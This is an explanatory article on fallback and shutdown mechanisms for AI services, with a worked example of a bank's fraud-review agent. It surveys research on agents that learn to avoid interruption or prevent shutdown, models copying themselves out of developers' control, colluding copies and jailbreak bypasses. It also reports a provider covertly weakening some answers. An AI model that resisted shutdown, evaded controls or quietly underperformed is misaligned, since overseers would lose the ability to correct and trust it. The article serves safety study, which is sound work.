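# Fallback Mechanisms for AI Systems: Design, Costs and Testing

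## What a fallback is and what research on it asks

A fallback for an AI system is a prepared way to stop relying on the system and either continue the service by other means or end it safely. Hospitals and power companies have long had fallbacks for equipment and supply failures. Fallbacks now matter for AI too, because organisations give AI systems work that other people depend on from minute to minute. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that around three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. Shelby (2026) cites the survey in *The AI Resilience Gap* and describes AI entering credit decisions and transaction monitoring. A firm that uses AI in this way has to decide in advance what will do the work if the system fails, its supplier withdraws it, or someone discovers that it is dangerous to run.

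*Shutdown* means halting all or part of a running AI system, which people can do at several points between the model and the tools it acts through. *Rollback* means restoring an earlier state of a model, its software or the data it changed. In a *human takeover*, people do or direct the work that the AI system did. The *substitute* is whatever replaces the AI system: an older or weaker model, a system built for one task, ordinary software, or manual work. A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave a stopped system without it causing further harm. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in a service.

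The definition of a fallback includes preparation. Shelby, who writes on how financial firms survive disruption, holds that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If a firm names manual work as its fallback but has let the staff go or let their skills lapse, it has no fallback, even if its risk register lists one.

Suppose a bank runs an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, on a model from an outside provider. The agent reviews 6,000 flagged card payments an hour and can block payments, issue refunds and email customers. If it starts issuing wrong refunds, the bank can prevent more of them by switching it off, but within two hours 12,000 payments will be waiting for review. The bank will pay for the fraud among them if it lets them through, while holding them will leave honest customers at tills with cards that don't work.

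### Fail-safe and fail-operational

AI research has borrowed engineers' terms for this difficulty. A system is *fail-safe* if stopping it is safe, and *fail-operational* if its service has to continue despite the failure.

The emergency stop on an escalator is a fail-safe mechanism. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats it as the simplest stop mechanism because the hazard is visible, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. A sudden stop without cause can still injure riders. Cutting off a hospital's power, by contrast, would endanger patients on ventilators, so the hospital keeps generators that take over when the mains supply fails. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The wording fits an escalator better than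 a hospital, and Perez notes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that vehicle engineers use these words inconsistently, and proposed strict definitions. They define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a given combination of faults *f*, they set a value *o(f)* at 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still performs its function, at 0 if it stays in a safe state but no longer performs the function, and at −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, *p_a(f)*, with the performance that people expect of a fault-free system, *p_nom*. This yields four classes:

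- Fail-safe: *o(f)* = 0. The system ceases its function and moves to a well-defined safe condition.
- Fail-operational: *o(f)* = 1 and *p_a(f)* ≥ *p_nom*. The function continues at full performance.
- Fail-degraded: *o(f)* = 1 and *p_a(f)* < *p_nom*. The function continues at reduced performance, as when a car engine drops into "limp home" mode.
- Fail-unsafe: *o(f)* = −1. The system cannot keep to a safe state.

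By these definitions, most AI fallbacks would be fail-degraded, because an older model or a team of reviewers will usually do the work more slowly or less well. Other engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely. Stolte and colleagues quote Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing, who applies the term to systems that maintain minimal service after a failure. This looser sense is more useful for AI services, because the practical question is whether the service can be allowed to stop at all.

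Two other points in the taxonomy also apply to AI. First, whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings. A self-driving car that pulls over after a fault relies on other drivers to steer around it, just as the bank's halted agent relies on someone to deal with the queue. Second, each class applies to a particular combination of faults, not to a system as a whole. A bank that keeps an older model in reserve may be able to keep working through an outage of the newer one but have no defense against a manipulation that works on both.

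### The 2024 proposal for "safe fallback"

In March 2024 Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, proposed in an online post that regulators require AI providers to build and test fallbacks in advance. He argued that unplugging a dangerous AI system would be harder than people commonly assume. No simple off switch exists by default, and once society relied on AI to watch for card fraud, set medication doses or coordinate food supplies, a shutdown could cost millions of dollars or lead to deaths. Providers would also have skewed incentives, because they and their customers gain from keeping the system on, while much of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else. Requiring providers to pay for a fallback beforehand would make it easier to decide to shut the system down. Scher cited the requirement that hospitals have backup power as a precedent, though he saw two differences.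 People may switch an AI system off deliberately while it is still running, and nobody yet knows what the right substitute is.

He listed four kinds of threat that might trigger a fallback:

- Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their makers did not intend, coordinate to seize power or to copy themselves out of their developer's control.
- A jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards) or a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in a model) spreads widely and causes major failures.
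- An ordinary bug badly damages the performance of one model.
- Malicious users do harm with AI in a way that is hard to trace to particular accounts, for instance in a cyberattack.

The bug was the most ordinary of the four, and something similar had happened a few weeks earlier, when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, began producing nonsense. OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. A failure of that length at the invented bank would affect 42,000 payments.

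A withdrawal in June 2026 only partly fits the list. As Perez recounts, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the finding justified the order, but because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until July 1. Deployers that had built on those models needed a substitute, whether or not the models were dangerous.

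In Scher's worked example, a company uses GPT-5, then a future model, to watch its network for intruders. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack. It sends a fallback notice to customers who use the model for cyber-defence and immediately routes their requests to the older GPT-4, rewriting the prompts into the format that works best for it. OpenAI also makes its jailbreak detection more sensitive, and the company puts human security experts on call to back up the weaker model. GPT-5 returns to service once people have stopped and analysed the threat and made fixes. Both organisations have planned and tested all these steps beforehand.

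The example depends on assumptions that Scher treated as open questions. The approach works only for models on servers that people control. If capable models come to run on their own elsewhere, or if freely downloadable models become strong enough, he thought it might prove nearly useless, although a fallback could still make shutting down a data centre less painful. The example also assumes that society deploys AI widely while misaligned systems are still a danger, but capabilities might instead advance well ahead of deployment. Many uses, such as a student's AI tutor, can stop for a while without serious harm and need no such rule.

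Scher had thought about the proposal for only about 15 hours, called his ideas "unconfident", had no particular plans to continue, and did not know how it ranked against other AI governance priorities. The post is therefore best read as a statement of a problem. It contains no cost estimate and no test of a mechanism. Its most useful part is the call for a research field, with a long list of questions that fall into six groups.

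| Group | What Scher asks | The same question at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Which services must stop under which threat, and can people stop part of a system? | Can the bank take away the agent's power to issue refunds and leave it reviewing payments? |
| Substitutes | What is safe to switch to, and does it share the fault? | Would an older model fall for the same trick? |
| Permissible downtime | How long can each service stand still, and which should switch first? | How long can the queue grow before the harm to customers is too great? |
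| Cost | What damage does a shutdown do, how much performance does a weaker system lose, and do the rules slow down careful firms? | What does it cost to keep a second model and trained reviewers ready? |
| Resistance | Does the mechanism hold against an AI system that tries to prevent its own shutdown? | Could the agent delay or evade the switch? |
| Return to service | How does anyone know that the threat is over and the repair works? | Who checks the agent before it may issue refunds again? |

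These groups of questions affect one another. A service that can tolerate only seconds of downtime, such as a self-driving car, needs its substitute already loaded on idle processors, which cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Choosing a substitute is hardest when the threat is misalignment. If people no longer trust any model from the past five years, the last one they still trust may be too weak for the job, and Scher suggested narrow systems or non-AI methods as better options. A misaligned system might also resist being replaced, which complicates the other questions. Scher asked whether developers should build fallback models in secret, so that such a system is unlikely to understand the procedure meant to replace it, and whether fallback systems need to be completely separate from the normal ones.

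### The field in 2025 and 2026

Parts of this agenda soon appeared in broader lists of research priorities. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several governments' AI safety institutes. It gives two reasons why shutdown is hard even when the system does not resist. The first is that AI systems may be spread over many places. The second, which is the fail-operational problem, is that a critical task such as driving has to pass to a specialised system that limits the risk after the shutdown. The *Consensus* also discusses "override protocols", which replace a harmful system or its output with a safe one, and identifies balancing efficiency and safety as the main obstacle.

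For emergency preparedness, the contributors call for research on how to respond quickly without creating new vulnerabilities. They ask how to isolate a compromised component while critical functions keep running, and how to verify that response mechanisms withstand human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI. They treat systems that actively resist shutdown as a separate and harder problem. The document covers technical research but not policy, which may explain why its section on intervention includes no questions about how long a service may be down or who should pay for spare capacity.

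*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists about 400 research questions from a government perspective. Scher also wrote the 2024 post. Barnett and Scher believe that current AI development will probably end in catastrophe, and they want an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. This is much broader than a fallback for one service, but their highest-priority questions include what a suitable emergency response plan would be for AI developers and for the US government.

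Beneath it they ask how the world would shut down a capable system that had copied itself out of its developer's control, which cheap preparations would help, and what the emergency plans of other fields can teach. They also ask how circuit breakers could stop failures from cascading through stock markets, power grids and software, and they cite the 2024 proposal under a related question about cascades among AI systems. Another question is whether there are several independent ways to shut down a data centre if necessary. These questions can be useful even to readers who don't share their forecast, since a provider's ordinary outage also calls for a plan and a chain of command.

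Later work in separate disciplines has begun to turn such questions into design requirements. In operations research, *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a graded response for a system that leaves its tested range. The system first narrows the actions it may take, then reverts to conservative policies, and under sustained high risk waits for human authorisation. A safety-engineering analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), requires that a deployment never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. The bank would breach that requirement if it dismantled its older fraud rules once the agent was working. Shelby discusses nearly the same case, where a firm replaces its transaction-monitoring rules engine with a machine-learning model and scraps the old engine. He calls such a dependency "irreducible" because losing the model means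 losing the service. His examples are stylised and his classification is qualitative, so a firm can use them to find a missing fallback but not to judge how well an existing one would perform.

Practice is less advanced. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for AI vendors' documented procedures for limiting, suspending, retiring or terminating access to their models, and found four vendors that offer them in part. Lawmakers have given the least attention to returning systems to service. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may run again.

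## Shutdown: where a running system can be stopped

An AI agent runs on several machines at once, usually owned by different firms. The model only produces text. When the bank's agent decides on a refund, the model outputs a request, and an ordinary program carries it out through an account the bank has opened for the program. Perez bases his account of shutdown on this division. A model may write that it refuses to be switched off, but the refusal has no effect unless the program acts on it. People can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking its password or cutting its connection.

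Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agent.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The model produces nothing further | Instructions that the program already holds |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program loses a tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
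| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program halts | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program may also start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, including actions it has already set going |
| The chips beneath the model | Chip maker or regulator | The model has no processors to run on | Everything on other hardware |
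| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment stops | Everything that runs elsewhere |

The list is not exhaustive. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 exposed another site, the channel through which a group of agents communicated.

Suppose the bank's agent has wrongly decided to refund £180. The program has received the model's request and put the refund in a queue, and will pass it to the bank's payment service in 20 seconds. The bank discovers the fault while the refund is still in the queue.

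If the provider halts the model's output, the refund still goes out because the program no longer needs the model to send it. Switching off the model's servers doesn't stop the refund either, and it cuts off every other customer of those servers. The same is true of withholding the chips. All three measures prevent only later wrong refunds.

The bank can stop refunds more effectively at the tool interface, which it controls itself. If the bank revokes the program's permission to issue refunds, the payment service will reject its refund requests. The program may then try another route. If it can also adjust account balances or email the bank's refund team, it might still get the money to the customer.

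Shutting down the program's server stops the refund if the queue exists only in that server's memory. Many systems save their queues so that work survives a crash, and a restarted program will then send the refund later. Cutting the power to the bank's machines has the same weakness and can also corrupt the logs. The bank may then not know whether the refund was sent before the cut, and could pay it twice when the program restarts. Cutting the power at the provider's data centre does not affect the refund.

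Once the payment service has paid the refund, stopping the system at any of the six sites is too late, and the bank has to reverse the payment. While the refund is still pending, the sensible order is to revoke the refund permission, stop the program, clear its queue, and only then go to the provider if the model itself is at fault. The bank can do most of this alone, but only if it knows beforehand where its queues are and which permissions the agent holds.

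### When stopping does harm

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

The standard concerns physical machines, but its categories carry over to software quite well. A category 0 stop of the bank's agent would kill the program and cancel its passwords immediately, perhaps after it had blocked a customer's card but before it had told her why. In a category 1 stop, the agent would accept no new payments, finish or cancel those in progress, record where each one stood, and then shut down. A category 2 stop would end the agent's actions but keep the program running so that engineers could examine it. The best choice depends on the fault. A controlled stop suits an ordinary bug,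 but it gives an agent that is misaligned or under an attacker's control more time to act, and a wind-down that the agent itself carries out depends on its cooperation.

An abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. This is because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown as a sequence, with several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, a *safety instrumented system*, made up of sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Engineers also commonly design the plant so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards the safe state.

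Perez describes two failures of these layers that bear on AI. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms reported high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate. The gas release that followed killed four workers. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut down the plant. A software shutdown mechanism is itself a target, which is a reason to keep an agent's stop controls where the agent cannot reach them.

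Stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the rear guard of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. On modern London trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

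This arrangement works only if people know that someone has received their signal. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm, but they saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Stopping the bank's agent would affect other systems in a similar way. Merchants' systems would keep sending payments, and other programs would keep waiting for the agent's answers. Unless the bank tells them that the agent has stopped, they may resend requests or treat silence as approval.

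The derailment at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a system can become dangerous after people have stopped it. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which would lose pressure without a running locomotive. Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

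The firefighters followed their instructions, but the parked train was safe only while its engine ran. An AI service can have the same problem. Suppose the bank's agent places a 30-minute hold on each suspicious payment and renews the hold until a person has reviewed the payment. If the bank stops the agent, nothing seems to happen at first, but over the next half hour the holds lapse and the fraudulent payments go through. To know whether it can stop the agent safely, the bank has to find out what depends on the agent continuing to run.

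### Stopping part of a system

Stopping part of a system does less collateral damage than stopping all of it, if the people in charge can separate the dangerous part from the rest. They may be able to divide the system by user, function or region.

Suspending a user is the most familiar form of shutdown. A 2024 Chinese technical document on generative AI services provides for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. This works when the harm comes from identifiable accounts, but not when it comes from a fault in the model, which affects every account.

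Stopping a function means removing one ability or permission and leaving the rest. The bank can stop the agent from issuing refunds while letting it continue to review payments. The bank would also need to check what else the agent can still do, since an agent that can email customers could promise refunds it can no longer issue. A provider can also restrict functions inside its own service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, which diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. After the government's order that month, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and access then returned in stages. This narrower stop was technically possible, but nobody had prepared it, so every user lost access in the meantime.

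Dividing users into groups can be harder, as Anthropic found with nationality. A provider can separate a region more easily if it serves that region from separate servers or knows where its customers are, but software that disguises a user's location makes this less reliable. A deployer may also have customers in one region and servers in another, so the provider and deployer both need to know in advance what a regional stop would cover.

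A system can also be divided in other ways. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments, but continued to develop it. Some researchers propose separate communication channels for AI agents, which a provider could close without cutting off people who use the same service. All of these stops depend on boundaries built before the emergency.

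### Off-switches in chips

The provider and deployer can use ordinary software to stop a running system at most of the six sites, but no established mechanism lets an outside authority halt chips once a buyer has them. Export controls restrict who may acquire a chip but not what the owner does with it afterwards.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop unless someone regularly authorises them to continue, just as silence meant stop on the Metropolitan Railway. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, which may be shielded and disconnected from the internet.

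The design spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and keeps a count of how many operations it may still perform. The count starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number for one-time use and sends it to an authorising body, which returns a licence carrying a digital signature for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its count. Every operation reduces the count by one, and when the count reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation. Because each licence is valid for only one random number, the owner cannot reuse an old one.

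The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need about 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of the chip. The number of blocks is also the main defence, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them, and then repeat the work on every chip. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, not to make every single chip impossible to unlock.

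The scheme has weak points outside the chip. A thief who obtained the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to act together to use the keys. He also recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work, but this makes the switch slow. If a licence has two days left when renewal is refused, the bank's agent could review another 288,000 payments, at 6,000 an hour, before the chips stop. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but a brief network fault would then cause an outage for every service that depends on the chips.

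A chip-level switch therefore suits stolen chips or prohibited AI development better than a sudden fault in a working service. It also works only on new chips, and replacing the existing stock would take years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controls built into hardware as low in technological readiness, meaning that they lack even working prototypes. It rates data-centre controls as high, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. For the next few years, authorities who want to stop a large model will have to rely mainly on people with access to the data centre.

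### The limit set by copies

The paper's appendix on emergency shutdown considers AI systems that have escaped their developer's control. If such a system runs only in data centres, Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down once located. Investigators might find it by tracing its internet addresses. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms could check their customers' identities more strictly to make it harder for the system to rent computers or earn money.

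They are much less confident about stopping a system that has spread to many personal computers. Finding every copy might be impossible, and they say it is unclear whether any technical means could shut down such a system. They suggest further research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying pervasive cyber weapons.

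Such measures could cause enormous collateral damage. Cutting a region's power would also stop water pumps, telephones and payment systems, and hospitals would depend on their generators. An electromagnetic pulse could damage equipment people need for the recovery. Copies of the system outside the area would keep running. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how many copies each measure would reach or how many people it would harm, so their list doesn't establish that any of these options would be better than the threat.

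People can also spread copies of a model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can then download and run it. Thieves may also steal weights. In either case the provider cannot stop the copies, because it controls neither their output nor their servers. Barnett and colleagues discuss models that would run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights harder to use, but they rate this as low in readiness too. Petrie's switches could reach copies on licensed AI chips, but not copies small enough to run on older or ordinary computers.

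Open weights give an operator more control over its own service, even though they leave the world with less control over the model. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can stop the model without asking a provider, and no provider can withdraw the model from it. Barnett and Scher leave open how far a dangerous model would have to spread before a worldwide off-switch became infeasible. They also ask how to protect such a switch from hackers, or from a misaligned AI system that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

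### Why a system may avoid being stopped

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear or survival instinct. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains this using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards. If the agent collects nothing after shutdown, it does better by preventing shutdown when it expects positive rewards from continuing, and by shutting itself down when it expects losses. It is indifferent only if it expects exactly zero from continuing.

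*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave the earliest detailed mathematical treatment of interruptions during learning. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. If half of its trips fail like this, carrying is worth about 0.5 on average, less than the reward for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator wanted only to keep the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions changed the task it learns.

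Their remedy is to override the robot's behaviour for a while and keep the interruption out of what it learns about the task. Let *π* be the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and *π_INT* the policy that it must follow during an interruption. After a history of events *h*, the probability that it takes action *a* is

*θ_t I(h) π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a|h)*

Here *I(h)* indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and *θ_t* limits the chance that the interruption takes effect. That chance has to stay below 1 at first so that the agent can explore, and it rises towards 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

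A small example in the paper shows how an agent can fail this test. The agent values reward at each step half as much as reward at the step before. One route gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a place where people can interrupt the agent. The other gives 0.9 per step and avoids that place. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the second 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first route is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that includes interruptions in its calculation therefore chooses the second route, where people can't interrupt it.

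Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, avoids this problem under certain conditions. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if it doesn't, so a forced action doesn't lower the estimate. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions do distort what it learns, but a simple modification corrects this. They also prove that even an ideal agent, one too powerful for any real computer to run, can be safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments, so greater intelligence doesn't make resistance inevitable.

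The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often, and that the designers have specified the right rewards. A bank can't guarantee any of these conditions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification. When several agents learn together, interruptions may also change the joint policy that a central server learns for all of them, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines.

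In "The Shutdown Problem" (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley studies how an agent's preferences affect whether it can be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his first theorem, which concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent compares *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It expects lottery *U* if nobody presses the button and lottery *P* if someone does. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. He proves that the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers *U* to *P*, and will reliably cause someone to press it if it prefers *P* to *U*.

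Thornley's further theorems, in Perez's summary, show that such agents will often interfere even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, including patience and the ability to discriminate between options, strengthen the incentive. If the bank rewards its agent for preventing fraud over the next year, the agent has more to lose from a shutdown than if the reward depended only on the current payment. The theorems don't show that the agent will succeed, or that interfering is always worth what it gives up. Designers can try to ensure that the agent would lose more by tampering than it could gain.

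Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where a person can switch off a robot and the robot can disable the switch. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's agent believes a refund has a 60% chance of being right, gaining 100 points, and a 40% chance of being wrong, losing 100 points. Acting at once is worth 20 points on average. Waiting for a reviewer who always stops wrong refunds and allows right ones is worth 60, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone.

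This reason depends on how good the reviewer is. If the reviewer is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 60 − 100*e*, which is more than acting at once if *e* is below 40%. If the agent is 95% sure that the refund is right, the limit falls to 5%. An agent that is certain gains nothing from waiting and loses if the reviewer makes any mistakes. Uncertainty therefore gives an agent a reason to leave the switch working only while it has reason to trust people's judgement more than its own, and an agent that is confident but wrong has the least reason to defer.

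In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon set three conditions for solving the shutdown problem: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the shutdown, and it works effectively the rest of the time. They prove that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express a rule that evading shutdown is never acceptable, because a large enough reward for the task could outweigh any finite penalty. The designer has to rank the stop command above every other goal, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. This makes the agent obedient, but as Perez points out, the solution still relies on surrounding infrastructure to bring the service to a safe state.

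Researchers disagree about how much danger this creates. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that for most possible goals, an optimal agent would tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as pursuing goals catastrophically, and that feasible technical measures might remove the threat. It adds that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. This last point seems right for systems that developers train deliberately, since their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. It is less reassuring when nobody knows what goals the training has produced.

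Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in artificial tests, which shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Perez concludes that people should use controls that an agent cannot alter or get around, rather than rely on its training or instructions to make it stop. Those controls also have to check who is giving the order. In one case he cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

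## Substitutes: a weaker model, a narrower system or no AI

When the bank stops its agent, something else has to review 6,000 payments an hour. Anthropic has documented one way to switch between AI models, which it built into Claude Fable 5. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Flagged requests include attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

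This fallback handles single requests to prevent misuse. But a deployer that moves a whole service to another model must take much the same steps, and each can fail.

### Making the switch

The deployer first has to detect that the main model has failed. An outage is easy to detect because requests fail or time out. Refusals are harder to detect because, as Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains, a refused request returns a technically successful response with a refusal code inside it, so monitoring software that counts errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and substitute answers separately, and to raise an alert when the two numbers diverge. Counting errors or refusals would not catch the bank's wrong refunds, because they look like ordinary output.

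Anthropic's own apps automatically send a flagged request to another model unless the user turns this off. Companies that call the model from their own software have to set up the switch, and until they do, a flagged request goes unanswered. They can name up to three substitutes for the system to try in order, or let Anthropic choose. Only a refusal activates the switch. If Fable 5 is overloaded or its servers fail, the customer gets an error, so a bank using this feature would still have no fallback for an outage. The setting also has to be added separately to model calls made by an agent's tools and to code that retries failed requests.

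Models accept different settings, so a request written for one may not work on its substitute. Anthropic's system rejects a request at the outset if any named substitute lacks a feature that the request uses. This is inconvenient, but the bank finds most incompatibilities before it needs the substitute. The built-in switch sends the substitute the same prompt and lets the developer change only a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer. If the older model needs differently worded instructions, as in Scher's example, the bank has to program the retry itself.

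A switch in the middle of an answer is riskier. If a classifier intervenes after Fable 5 has started sending its answer, the substitute receives the text produced so far but no tool requests. If the bank's program issues each refund as soon as the model requests it, Opus 4.8 would have no record of the refund and might request it again. Anthropic tells developers to drop these unfinished tool requests from the conversation, but the bank would also have to make its program wait for the complete answer before issuing any refunds.

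The bank should also check the substitute's output. The bank's software can reject malformed decisions and refunds above a set limit. It can also compare the share of payments each model blocks. If the newer model blocked 1% last week and the older one is blocking 4% today, the older one is probably blocking many honest customers. Anthropic's switch does not include such a check, and only the deployer knows what normal output looks like for its service.

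Finally, people need to know that the switch has happened. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its apps show users a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back. Microsoft's guidance for designers notes that users may not notice a switch between systems that perform similarly, but suggests that telling them is particularly appropriate when the stakes are high.

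At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that users could not see, on requests about developing frontier AI models. The model still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. Within days, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026).

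Labels also matter to researchers, because anyone who tests Fable 5 without recording which model answered may partly be testing Opus 4.8. For this reason, Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, records which model gave each answer.

### Hot, warm and cold standby

How fast a switch can be depends on how ready the substitute is. Engineers call a standby *hot* if it is already running and can take over the full load almost immediately, *warm* if it is partly running, and *cold* if someone has to start it or set it up first. Suppose the bank keeps an older model on its own servers and needs ten processors to review all its payments with it. With invented but plausible switching times, the choice looks like this:

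| Standby | State before the failure | Switching time | Payments waiting by then | Idle processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | The model is loaded on all ten processors | 3 seconds | 5 | 10 |
| Warm | The model is loaded on two; the other eight do work that can be interrupted | 5 minutes | 400 | 2 |
| Cold | The model is in storage, with no processors reserved | 4 hours | 24,000 | 0 |

A warm standby suits the bank if it reviews the largest payments first, but would not suit a self-driving car. A cold standby is enough for work that can wait until the next day, such as a monthly report on fraud.

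The bank could avoid idle processors by using an older model on a provider's servers. For single requests from Fable 5, Opus 4.8 works as a hot standby because it is already serving other customers. The main weakness is limited capacity. Anthropic warns that if the substitute is overloaded, or the customer has reached its usage limit, the system doesn't attempt the fallback and returns the refusal. A bank that sends 6,000 requests an hour and has 2% of them flagged needs room for 120 an hour on the older model. If the provider withdraws the newer model, as happened in June 2026, the bank needs room for all 6,000, and other customers will be moving their work at the same time.

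### How much Fable 5 diverted, and what it lost

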